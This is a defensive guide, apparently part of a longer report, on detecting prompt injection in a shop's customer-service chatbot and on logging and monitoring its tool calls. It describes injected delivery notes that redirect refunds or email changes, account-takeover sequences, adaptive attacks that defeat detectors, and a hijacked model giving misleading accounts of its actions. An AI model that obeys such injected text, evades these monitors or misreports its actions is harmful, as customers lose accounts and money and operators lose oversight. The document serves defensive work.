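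The developer first writes about 30 pairs of messages. One message in each pair is within the policy, such as "Where is my order?", and the other is outside it, such as a request for help with a history essay. The software runs all of them through the chatbot's model and records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each message. It does this separately for each layer. Subtracting the average state for permitted messages from the average for forbidden ones gives a direction, *v*, that represents a conflict with the policy. For a new message with internal state *h*, the score in that layer is:

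*s* = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

PVDetector measures how far the new message lies in the forbidden direction. It combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two groups and flags the message if the total passes a threshold.

The method works because a successful attack changes what the model does without fully hiding the conflict. In the developers' tests, injected instructions lowered the scores of forbidden requests, but those scores stayed well above the scores of harmless messages. With the recipe chatbot, PVDetector missed fewer than 1% of attacks of every type and flagged between 0.3% and 2.7% of harmless questions. Each check took about a tenth of a second. Another test used a factory chatbot that could read data but not change it, much like a support chatbot that may look up orders but not edit accounts. PVDetector missed no attacks there and flagged 3.7% of harmless requests.

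Wang and colleagues did not test a customer-service chatbot, and customers send odder messages than recipe users do. A shoe shop's customer might ask for proof of purchase for an insurance claim after a fire, or for help closing the account of a parent who has died. PVDetector may classify these legitimate requests as forbidden if the policy and the example pairs mention only orders and returns. The published error rates probably understate this problem because the researchers dropped harmless questions that the chatbot itself refused. On one Qwen model, these were 21% of the questions for the recipe chatbot and 25% for the travel planner. The shop can add unusual requests to its permitted examples and send flagged customers to an employee instead of refusing to help.

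PVDetector has the opposite weakness. It can miss attackers who ask for something the policy allows, and it would probably have found no conflict in the Instagram attackers' requests. An operator also needs access to the model's internal states and should write its own example pairs. When the researchers reused the travel planner's pairs for the recipe chatbot on Llama 3.1, PVDetector missed 27% of one type of attack.

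### Checking messages, retrieved content and tool results

An operator can check text when the customer sends it, when the chatbot retrieves it from a knowledge base, or when a tool returns it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) argues that defending only one stage leaves the others open to attack. The paper's combination of layers reduced the average attack success rate across three models from 71.4% to 11.3%. It flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs and added about 61 milliseconds of latency.

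A check on the customer's message can catch only direct injection. In the seller's attack, the customer asks an ordinary question, so the message contains no attack to detect. Attacks are also hardest to tell from normal use in customer messages, because both contain instructions. Methods that compare the message with the chatbot's purpose, such as PVDetector or written rules, are therefore better suited to this check than methods that look for any instruction.

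The operator has more time to check help pages, because it can check each one when the crawler adds it to the knowledge base, before any customer has asked about it, and again whenever the page changes. It can therefore use a slow detector and have an employee review the flagged pages. False alarms are likely, since help pages are full of instructions to customers, but holding a page for an hour for review does little harm. The operator can't check pages in advance if the chatbot fetches them from the open web during a conversation.

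Software needs to check tool results during the conversation, and how it presents them to the detector greatly affects the number of false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values, the share of harmless results that the detector PIGuard flagged fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the type of text. When Liu labelled the τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

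The shop can go further and check only the fields that outsiders write. If the detector reads the delivery note separately, the shop can remove a flagged note and keep the delivery status. However, the detector then lacks context, which was part of the problem with bunq's filters.

A check that runs after the model proposes an action, as in AgentWatcher, can use the most information: the customer's request, the outside text and the intended tool call. It also runs less often if the operator limits it to consequential tools. But the model has already read the injected text by then, so its reply can still contain a phishing message unless the operator also checks replies.

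### When the attacker knows about the detector

Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published detectors and other safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. AgentWatcher and PVDetector did better in adaptive tests run by their own developers. Attacks adapted to AgentWatcher succeeded at most 9% of the time, and PVDetector detected every attack adapted to it. But developers have less reason than outsiders to keep trying until their own system breaks, and the AgentWatcher paper acknowledges that withstanding strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

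Detectors can still be worth the money, because many attackers reuse old texts, and a detector that recognises those texts forces them to write new ones. Suppose the shoe shop would otherwise suffer 37 successful attacks a year, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds a detector that catches 90% of attacks. If the detector's failures are unrelated to the model's, the number falls to about four. It will fall less if the attacks that fool the model also tend to be the ones the detector misses.

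Combining detectors can help for the same reason. Munirathinam tried prompt-shield on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. One of its detectors caught none of them alone, while a combination caught 22 and raised two false alarms. In a separate test, 20 attacks designed to avoid that detector all got past it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. Because the attacks targeted only one detector, the test gives little evidence of how the full set would perform against an attacker who prepares for all of them.

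The shop should also record what its detector flags, even if it sets the blocking threshold high enough that most honest customers aren't blocked. If it saves the flagged text with its source and the time, it still has a copy after the seller restores the original delivery note. Several flags from one seller's orders may also reveal an attack that is still in progress, including attempts the detector missed.

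## Monitoring tool calls: what to log and which patterns to flag

A flagged delivery note is a sign that someone may be attacking the shop's chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot did what the attacker wanted, the shop has to look at the chatbot's tool calls. The chatbot's replies can leave out a harmful action, and contestants in the prize competition often got a model to take one without mentioning it. Customers' messages can also look harmless, as when the Instagram attackers politely asked for a password reset.

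Tool calls are in one respect easier to judge than text, because an attacker can word an injection in endless ways, but a shoe shop's chatbot may have only four or five consequential tools, each with a few parameters.

### One record for each tool call

For each action, the log should show who was asking, whose account was affected, where each parameter came from, and which rule or confirmation allowed it, so that an investigator can determine whether the action was authorised. The table shows an invented record for the earlier example of a refund for €80 boots that never arrived.

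| Field | Refund record | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:03:22 | To put events from different systems in order |
| Conversation and call | Conversation 88213, call 3 | To link the call to the messages around it |
| Customer | C-2051, taken from the login | To see who was asking |
| Authentication level | Password and phone code, 13:58 | To see how strongly the customer proved their identity |
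| Model | Version requested and version that answered | To find out whether a model change caused the failure |
| System prompt and tool list | Prompt version 37, tool list version 12 | To rerun the conversation under the same instructions |
| Sources read | Order record, courier status and seller's note, each with a hash and a saved copy | To see what could have influenced the model |
| Tool | Refund to original card | To see what the model proposed |
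| Parameters | Order 4502, €80.00, card ending 1881 | To see exactly what the call would do |
| Provenance | Order from the customer's menu choice; amount and card from the payment record | To see who controlled each value |
| Permission decision | Allowed: courier lists parcel as lost, customer is under the monthly limit | To check the rule as well as the outcome |
| Confirmation | Customer approved the order, amount and card on screen, 14:03:15 | To show that the customer agreed to this refund |
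| Backend result | Refund R-7719 accepted, €80.00 | To see what really happened |
| Reply | Saved text, which mentions the €80 refund | To compare with the backend result |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. If the seller later restores the original delivery note, the shop can tell from the hash that the text has changed, but it needs the saved copy to see what the model read. The shop can also use the hash to find every other conversation in which the chatbot read exactly the same note.

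In a record of the seller's attack, most fields would look normal, but the provenance field would show that the new email address came from the seller's note, and the confirmation field would be empty.

### Tracing a parameter to its source

Provenance is easy to record when the application's code fills in a parameter, because the code can log the source when it retrieves the value. Provenance is much harder to record when the model writes the value. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, recommends linking each parameter to its sources and each tool result to the later steps that use it.

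*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a way to store these links in a graph. The user's prompt and every tool call are points, and arrows connect each parameter to the points that supplied its value. If the software can't identify a source, it treats the value as hostile. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. For example, if the chatbot reads a seller's note, follows a link in it to a tracking page and takes an email address from that page, the address has passed through two untrusted retrievals. *Agent-Sentry* treats this as a sign that an attacker is hiding where the address came from.

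Searching trusted records for the same value is not enough. Suppose a customer returns €20 socks from an order that also contained €80 boots, and the seller's note contains an instruction to refund €80. A simple search finds "80" in the shop's payment record and marks the amount as trusted. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a method that would identify the facts the amount depends on and then link each fact to the text that supports it. Here the facts are which item the customer returned and what it cost, so the trusted records support only €20.

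Even perfect tracing of values can miss an injection's influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may reword untrusted text, or use it to choose a tool without copying anything from it. For example, a note that falsely reports a lost parcel could lead the model to issue a refund, even if none of the refund call's parameters came from the note. The record should therefore list everything the model had read before the call.

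### What OpenTelemetry records, and what it leaves out

Many operators will use a standard log format instead of designing their own. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, includes conventions for generative AI. It records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and a list of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows one span for the whole agent, which contains a span for each call to the model and each tool the application runs.

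By default, the software records details such as model names, token counts and durations. It leaves out messages, tool parameters and tool results, which may contain personal data. A shop that keeps the default settings could see that the refund tool ran at 14:03, but not how much it refunded or to whom.

Optional fields fill part of this gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include fields for the system prompt, the retrieved documents, and each tool's parameters and result. The tool-call fields don't cover how the customer logged in, whether a permission check allowed the call, or where each parameter came from, so the shop has to add these. It should also add a hash of each retrieved document, because the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score, and the text stored under an identifier can change.

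Sampling traces and shortening messages save storage but can destroy evidence. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. If the shop keeps one in 100, it will probably lose the traces of all two or three successful attacks that the earlier calculation predicted for a year. It should therefore keep every trace that contains a consequential tool call. The conventions also let software shorten long messages, which could cut off the injected sentence.

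The conventions are still changing. Version 1.42.0 moved them to their own repository, according to the monitoring company Datadog (2026), and the software company TrueFoundry notes that they are still labeled "Development" there. The shop should test its detection rules after each update, because a rule that uses a field's old name will match nothing and raise no error.

### Evidence from each stage of a conversation

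A record of the tool call alone may not explain why the model proposed it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an AI application into eight stages and lists evidence to keep from them. The table applies part of the list to the shoe shop. Stage 3* is the paper's label for lookups the model may make while it works.

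| Stage | At the shoe shop | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer sends a message | The full text, including any invisible characters |
| 2 | The application fetches the list of tools | Changes to the configuration and system prompt, and who approved them |
| 3 | The application sends the combined prompt to the model | Where outside text stands in the prompt |
| 3* | The model draws on help pages or memory | Document identifiers, hashes, sources and dates; changes to memory and their authors |
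| 4 | The model proposes tool calls | The number of steps, and repeated attempts at the same call |
| 5 | The application runs the tools | Permission checks, unusual parameter values, calls per customer message, unexpected fields in the results |
| 6 | The application adds the results to the prompt | Where each result stands in the new prompt |
| 7 | The model writes its reply | Personal data found in the reply, and what a filter removed |
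| 8 | The customer receives the reply | Whether important actions had approval, and how soon anyone reversed them |

Separating stages 4 and 5 matters most for tool abuse. If the shop logs only the calls it carried out, it will have no record of attacks that the permission check stopped. It is also useful to measure how soon someone reverses an action. When several customers undo an email change within minutes, the shop should find out who requested those changes.

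Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed this scheme in a position paper but did not test it. Some of their signals would work badly in customer service. For example, they consider commands in a tool result a strong sign of an attack, but delivery notes consist largely of commands, such as "leave it with the neighbour".

### Why failed calls deserve attention

David C advises operators to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other systems. The NCSC guidance also recommends responding to failed calls. An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, so failed calls may alert the operator before any harm occurs.

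Acting on such a warning could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example of a weak tool, that chance was about 58% within 15 attempts. If the shop cuts the attacker off after three attempts, it falls to about 16%.

But the log of failed calls misses many attempted attacks, especially when the model resists injection well. If the model ignores the seller's note and answers the customer's question, it never makes the call that the permission check would refuse.

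### Rules that compare a call with its conversation

The simplest detection rule flags any consequential tool call unrelated to the customer's request. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the chatbot has no reason to change an email address. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a version of this rule. Before the agent reads any tool results, a language model writes a plan that lists the tools the request should need, the limits on some parameters and, where order matters, the sequence of steps. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in a few millionths of a second.

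Shavit replayed old AgentDojo runs in which attacks had succeeded 45.7% of the time. The full check reduced this to 3.3% but flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Checking only whether the plan included the tool gave most of the protection, reducing attack success to 10.2% and flagging 16% of harmless tasks. The rules about the order of steps reduced usefulness the most relative to the protection they added.

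Many of the false alarms came from harmless lookups. When Shavit let tools that only read the user's own data run unchecked, no additional attacks reached their harmful step. With that exception, and without rules about the order of tool calls, the check blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged others for review, while 4.3% of attacks succeeded. Fetching a web page still needed a check, because the address can carry data to an attacker.

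These results come from an older version of GPT-4o and assume that an agent whose call is blocked won't achieve the same thing another way. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the agent obeyed none of 20 injections even without the check, so the check had nothing to prevent. The check also has little value against an attacker who types to the agent directly, because the plan comes from the attacker's own request. When Shavit simulated another person taking over a session, the check did no better than chance.

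A related rule flags a parameter value that first appears in untrusted content. It covers tool calls where the tool fits the request but a value does not, such as the false courier address from the seller's note. An attacker who wants to receive money or data usually has to supply a destination, and the shop can check where it came from.

A sensitive change soon after a failed identity check is suspicious because someone who can't pass one check may look for an easier one. For example, a visitor might enter two wrong codes and then ask the chatbot to send the next code to a different address. Honest customers also mistype codes and lose access to old mailboxes, so this pattern doesn't prove an attack.

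After the chatbot acts, the shop can compare the changes made in the backend with the chatbot's reply. This would reveal the seller's concealed change of email address, but a chatbot may also omit a routine change to keep its reply short. The application can reduce the harm from omissions by listing the changes itself below each reply. It should also send notice of account changes to the customer's old email address, in case the person reading the chat is the attacker.

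### Rules that compare conversations

Some attacks look harmless until the shop compares several accounts. If the same new email address appears on many of them, a thief may be collecting the reset codes in one mailbox. Families and small businesses also share addresses, so some matches will be harmless. The shop can ignore capitalization and similar variations when it compares addresses, but the rule will still miss an attacker who uses a separate mailbox for each victim.

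The shop can also look for unusual rates and sequences of tool calls. A customer rarely needs five refunds in an hour, and a chatbot that reads many customer records and then sends an email may be leaking data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest watching for parameters far outside their normal range and for many tool calls after one message.

More general anomaly detectors learn what is normal and flag anything that differs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, found that none of the papers it covered dealt directly with execution-level anomalies. Shavit tested detectors that learned a user's usual tools, parameters and timing. When they flagged 5% of harmless calls, they caught only 7% to 12% of hijacked ones, compared with 76% for the plan check. The user sessions were artificial, so real customer histories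 might give better results. But one harmful call can look much like normal use, so it is safer to start with a few specific patterns.

A decoy record gives stronger evidence. The shop adds an invented customer to its database and flags any attempt by the chatbot to read that record, since nobody has an honest reason to ask about this customer. If the application ties every lookup to the login, a successful read also means the permission check has failed. A decoy will catch someone browsing through many accounts, but probably not someone targeting one particular customer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest a similar test for leaks between customers, in which the operator plants a unique string in one customer's data and searches for it in the chatbot's replies to other customers.

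### A worked example: three stolen accounts

Suppose the shop's chatbot can email a recovery code and let anyone who enters it set a new password. The code should go only to the address on file, but a bug lets the visitor choose another address. All seven rules are running, but they only raise alerts. The failed-check rule covers the previous 30 minutes on the same account, and the shared-address rule triggers at three accounts in a day. The provenance rule applies only to text from sources other than the visitor.

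One attacker makes the following series of calls.

| Time | Account | Tool call | Result | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Anna | Send a code to the address on file | Sent; visitor enters two wrong codes | None |
| 10:06 | Anna | Send a code to a new address | Sent | Sensitive change after a failed check |
| 10:08 | Anna | Set a new password | Done | Sensitive change after a failed check |
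| 10:21 | Ben | Send a code to the same new address | Sent | None |
| 10:23 | Ben | Set a new password | Done | None |
| 10:34 | Carla | Send a code to the same new address | Sent | One address on many accounts |
| 10:36 | Carla | Set a new password | Done | One address on many accounts |
| 10:50 | Decoy | Look up the account | Record returned | Decoy record read |

The failed-check rule fires first, at 10:06. An employee who receives the alert has two minutes to save Anna's account, which is unlikely to be enough. If the rule instead holds the call for review, Anna keeps her account. The attacker then skips the useless first step and takes Ben's account without triggering any rule.

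The shared-address rule would catch the attempt on Ben's account if it fired at the second account, but it would then also flag couples who share a mailbox. The rule about unrelated calls doesn't fire because the visitor asks for each step. Comparing replies with backend changes doesn't reveal the attempt either, because the chatbot accurately reports what it did. Three recoveries in half an hour may also be normal for a large shop.

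The shop could extend its provenance rule so that a visitor who isn't logged in can't supply the address for a recovery code. The rule would then flag the 10:06 call and the calls for Ben and Carla, and blocking them would stop every theft in the table. This repeats the comparison that the permission check should have made, so it protects the shop against a bug in that check, provided that the two checks don't share the faulty code.

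### When to block, hold or only alert

A rule should block a call when code can verify the facts and an honest customer has another way to get help. Holding a call for review is better when the pattern has common innocent explanations but the action would be hard to reverse. The remaining patterns should only alert employees, because they are weak evidence or can be detected only after the action.

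| Pattern | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential call unrelated to the request | Hold | Plans often leave out steps that honest customers need |
| Destination or amount known to come from untrusted content | Block | The customer can supply the value by an approved route |
| One contact address on many accounts | Alert at the second account, hold from the third | Some customers share an address |
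| Sensitive change soon after a failed check | Hold | Honest customers also fail checks |
| Unusual rate or sequence | Alert | Sales, strikes and product recalls also change behaviour |
| Decoy record read | Block and suspend the conversation | The chatbot has no legitimate reason to read it |
| Reply does not match the backend change | Alert, and hold later changes in the conversation | The first action has already happened |

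If a model only inferred where a parameter came from, the shop should hold the call instead of blocking it. Fixed limits, such as the monthly refund ceiling, should block calls even when the rule on unusual rates only raises an alert.

Holding many calls requires human reviewers, and customers won't wait long in a chat, so a second model can do the first review. In Shavit's tests, a reviewing model released about a quarter of the harmless calls that remained flagged and none of the 226 harmful ones. It took a median of 3.6 seconds per call. The model received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so text hidden in those results could not reach it directly. An attacker could still try to manipulate it through a parameter, which Shavit did not test.

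Rules that take little compute can also select which calls the second model reviews. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) compared this approach with reviewing every action, using recorded workplace tasks. Full review detected 81.5% of harmful runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Selective review detected 72.8% of harmful runs and flagged 5.9% of safe ones, with less than a third as many reviews. Selective review depends on well-chosen rules, and it detected only 37% of harmful runs before a model refined the rules and the review instructions. The refined version flagged 24% of safe runs in another part of the data, so its low rate of false alarms may not hold in other settings.

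The model provider's safeguards sometimes refused to review malicious traces, and Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as a flag. A shop that uses a commercial model as a reviewer should do the same, because treating a refusal as approval would let through some of the calls most likely to be attacks.

### Gaps between suppliers' logs

A tool call from the shop's chatbot may pass through a model provider, a cloud platform, a customer-records system and a payment company. *guardscope* (2026) describes controls that sit in a gateway between the agent and its tools, run inside a cloud provider's service, or record activity in the operating system. An operating system's log may show that a program contacted the payment company, but not which customer message led to the refund.

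*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends the software that connects the model to its tools as another natural point for logging and enforcement, because the agent's actions pass through it. An operator who buys a finished chatbot may not control that software. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that rigorous audit logging is impossible with only outside access to a closed system, and call on cloud providers to give operators more visibility. The shop can at least ask for tool-call logs before it signs a contract, and have its own backend record the conversation number and call number with every change.

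Those numbers also help the shop notice missing records. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard may mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can compare its log with the payment company's records each day. If the payment company made 412 chatbot refunds and the log contains 409, the shop needs to find the other three.

Records can also lack the detail a rule needs. In the tests by Zhang, Yang and Xu, the rules missed two harmful browser clicks because the log identified each button only by number and left out its text. Neither the software nor a person reading the log could tell what the agent had clicked.

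### Slow attacks

A rule that counts events over an hour or a day won't flag an attacker who takes one account a week. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend watching for users who repeatedly come close to a limit without crossing it. This works only if the attacker keeps using the same identity and needs many attempts.

Counting over a longer period helps detect some slow attacks. The shop could compare each new contact address with those from the past year to detect one that returns every few weeks. It can do this by storing a keyed hash of each address, calculated with a secret key, instead of the address itself. If the hashes were unkeyed, anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Keyed hashes still generally count as personal data under European privacy law.

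When the shop finds injected text stored in a form entry or a chatbot's memory, it should search the whole log for that text's hash. This search will miss the other notes if the seller changed a word in each one, so the shop should also look for notes from the same seller.

### Personal data, retention and tampering

A full log may contain more sensitive information than any single customer record, because customers tell a support chatbot about illness, debt and family disputes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that completes a booking correctly but saves the customer's full card details in its log. They recommend monitoring who reads the logs and measuring how many sensitive fields the software masks before saving them.

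This conflicts with the advice to keep full inputs and outputs, and the Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open problem. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. The shop could then let its monitoring team see tool names, permission decisions and masked parameters, and show the full conversation only to people investigating an alert. Masking should not remove the text of an injection, though, or investigators cannot reconstruct the attack.

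Saved attacks can also harm the people and software that read them. The log viewer should display everything as plain text, so that code in an old message can't run in an employee's browser, as it did in Lenovo's support system. Any AI model that searches the log should have no consequential tools, because it will read injected text.

How long the shop should keep its logs depends on how long it takes to discover attacks. The Instagram takeovers lasted 44 days before Meta noticed, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the logs from the first two weeks. The shop might keep full conversations for 90 days and the shorter records of consequential calls for a year or more, subject to privacy law. An alert should stop the automatic deletion of every conversation connected to it.

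Finally, the logs need protection from the agent they describe. Zhang, Yang and Xu store them in a separate environment where the agent can add events but cannot read, change or delete earlier ones. Their tests assume this protection holds. Even protected logs can mislead, since a hijacked model may write a misleading explanation of its own actions. Investigators should give more weight to the tool call and the backend result than to the model's account of its reasons.

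The shop can make later changes detectable by linking the records with hashes. If *r*(*i*) is record number *i* and *c*(*i*) is the code stored with it, then:

*c*(*i*) = hash(*c*(*i* − 1) followed by *r*(*i*))

Changing an old record changes its code and every code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the shop should regularly send the latest code to a system run by different people. If an insider then alters a refund record from last month, the recalculated codes will no longer match the copy on the other system.

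## Setting alert thresholds and testing the monitoring

Every alert takes up someone's time, and most will be about honest customers. Because attacks are so rare, a detector that correctly passes 99% of harmless conversations can still raise more than a hundred false alerts for every true one.

### Why most alerts are false

Let *a* be the share of conversations that contain an attack, *d* the share of attacks that the detector flags, and *f* its false-positive rate. Out of *N* conversations, the detector flags *N* × *a* × *d* attacks and *N* × (1 − *a*) × *f* harmless conversations. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

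precision = (*a* × *d*) / [*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*]

An invented retailer, much larger than the shoe shop, has a chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a day, ten of which are attacks. The detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, review takes 84 hours a day, the work of more than ten people. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alerts may not read the next one carefully.

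A higher detection rate would barely help, because even if the detector flagged all ten attacks, its precision would be only 1%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine false alerts a day.

The retailer can improve precision by checking its log of tool calls and raising an alert only when the detector flags a conversation in which the chatbot also called a consequential tool. Suppose the chatbot makes such calls in 2% of harmless conversations and in five of the ten attacks, independently of what the detector flags.

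| | Attacks | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 99,990 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, with a consequential tool call | 4.5 | about 20 | 18% |

Two people could review 25 alerts in about an hour. But the retailer would get no alert about attacks that don't need such a tool, like the phishing reply in bunq's app. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a detector may react to mentions of passwords and refunds, which often lead to a consequential call. If it flags 3% of the harmless conversations that lead to such a call instead of 1%, the retailer gets 60 false alerts and precision falls to 7%.

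Axelsson described this base-rate effect for intrusion detection in 2000, but tests of detectors for AI agents tend to hide it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One detector tested in the paper scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

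*StepShield* (2026) calculates that about 60% of a language-model judge's alerts would be true if about one run in twelve (8.1%) were bad, a base rate it calls realistic. At the invented retailer's rate of one attack in 10,000, the same judge would raise nearly 600 false alerts for every true one.

### False alarms in deployed systems

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for monitoring the AI agents its employees use, which covers more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts labelled 34% of the alerts they received as true, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false. The system had raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks on Uber's own benchmark.

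A customer chatbot may not reach similar precision to the 34% at Uber, because most of the true alerts there were about passwords and keys that employees had exposed, which happened far more often than other kinds of incident. There were soon more of these alerts than people could review, and Uber added a filter that blocks prompts containing such secrets.

The other system guards Uber's customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of what it should allow and wrongly allows less than 2% of what it should block. These are Uber's own figures, and the paper doesn't give the number of attacks or alerts, so outsiders can't calculate precision. The guardrail checks only customers' messages and the agent's final replies, so the figures don't show how well it would catch an unauthorised tool call.

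People can review many conversations if a company pays for it. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts checked 13,615 consultations handled by a deployed support agent over 19 days, or about 700 a day. However, they were looking for poor service and found errors in 12% of the consultations, about one in eight. The retailer's reviewers would find an attack in about one alert out of 112.

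### Choosing thresholds by cost

When Uber chose a model for its guardrail, one candidate approved only 7% of a set of hostile messages but blocked 7% to 15% of legitimate ones. The model Uber deployed approved 15% of the hostile messages and blocked at most 1% of the legitimate ones. Uber evidently considered blocked customers the greater cost. (The 15% is also hard to square with the production figure of under 2%, unless the hostile messages in production were much easier to recognise.)

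The shoe shop can make this choice explicitly. Suppose it can hold a tool call until an employee has reviewed it. Let *q* be the probability that the call is an attack, *L* the loss if an attack goes through, *R* the cost of a review and *B* the cost of delaying an honest customer. Letting the call run costs *q* × *L* on average. Holding it costs *R* + (1 − *q*) × *B*, because only honest customers suffer from the delay. If reviewers always decide correctly, holding the call is cheaper when:

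*q* > (*R* + *B*) / (*L* + *B*)

The table uses invented costs of €3 for a review and €5 for a delay.

| Tool | Loss from a missed attack | Hold the call if the probability of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | €1 | Never worth holding |
| Refund | €100 | 7.6% |
| Change of email address | €2,000 | 0.4% |

A single threshold for all tools would either overwhelm reviewers with alerts about small refunds or miss account takeovers. The estimated loss should also allow for repeated use of the same attack.

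If the software blocks the call without a review, *R* falls to zero but *B* rises, because the honest customer may get no help. If *B* is €20, blocking a €100 refund is cheaper than letting it run only if the probability of an attack is above about 17%.

A detector's score is not this probability. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites research showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a detector may have been trained on data with a far higher share of attacks than a shop sees. The shop can instead apply the precision formula to a range of scores. Suppose 30% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless calls score above 0.95, and one call in 10,000 is an attack. A call scoring above 0.95 then has a 2.9% chance of being an attack, so the shop should hold an email change but let a refund run. If attacks are ten times as common, the chance is 23%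 and the shop should hold the refund too. Nobody knows the attack rate exactly, so the shop should try several values before settling on a threshold.

Reviewers may also run out of time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that, in practice, review capacity determines how many false positives an operator can accept. The shoe shop has six hours a day for alerts, which is enough to review 72. If it gets more than that, it should raise the threshold first for the tools where a missed attack would do the least harm. It can also group alerts that involve the same text, so that a seller's note that appears in 200 orders needs only one review.

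Some detectors don't allow such fine adjustment. If a model judge gives its highest score to 3% of harmless conversations, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%.

### Harmless conversations from the operator's own traffic

To measure false positives, the shop needs harmless conversations from its own chatbot, including the tool results, because a detector can perform very differently on other data. ProtectAI v2 flagged 67% of harmless tool results in Liu's customer-service test, but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. In Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher tests, PIGuard hardly affected an agent's work on AgentDojo, but it reduced the share of harmless web tasks completed in another set from 99% to 8%.

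A simple way to set a threshold, used in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), is to score the harmless examples and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated prompts may produce a very different false-positive rate with real users. The rate can change even within one benchmark. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds to raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but the rate on the test data was 18.7% to 20.0%.

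Small samples are part of the problem. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless cases. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 cases, and the 0.009% limit that the invented retailer would need requires about 33,000. The retailer should count each whole conversation as one case, because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, ten independent checks will produce at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless conversations.

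The test set should include harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a delivery note that tells the courier to ignore the old address. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that standard detectors of one type flagged 92% to 98% of such look-alikes. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced this to between 3% and 16%.

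Someone also has to confirm that the harmless conversations are harmless. At Uber, a stronger model labels sampled conversations without access to the guardrail's decision. People then settle the cases where the label and the decision differ, and check some of those where they match. Uber tests each change on examples other than the ones that prompted it, so a new rule can't pass just because it fits those cases.

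### Authorised attacks on the whole system

An operator can learn little about missed attacks from ordinary traffic. The invented retailer's detector misses one attack a day among about 99,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has only a 1% chance of finding it. The operator therefore has to stage attacks to measure how many the detector catches.

The shoe shop should give its testers written permission, test accounts, a spending limit and a way to stop the exercise. The testers should attack by each route that outsiders can use. For example, one tester plants text in the delivery note of a test order, and another asks the chatbot where the parcel is. The exercise should continue until an employee has stopped the resulting action or failed to notice it, because testing the detector alone would not reveal a missing log field or an alert sent to the mailbox of someone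 who has left the company.

In an exercise at Uber, attackers added their own tool to an AI assistant, then gave the assistant a deceptive prompt to run a malicious command. Li and colleagues report that the monitoring detected both the manipulation and the attempt to run the command, but one exercise can't establish a detection rate.

Testers should repeat each attack, because the same injection may fail once and succeed the next time. Gao ran each case ten times. One monitor had a ranking score of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. The shop should record how many attempts its monitoring caught and in how many scenarios it missed at least one harmful action.

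### Planted events and retesting

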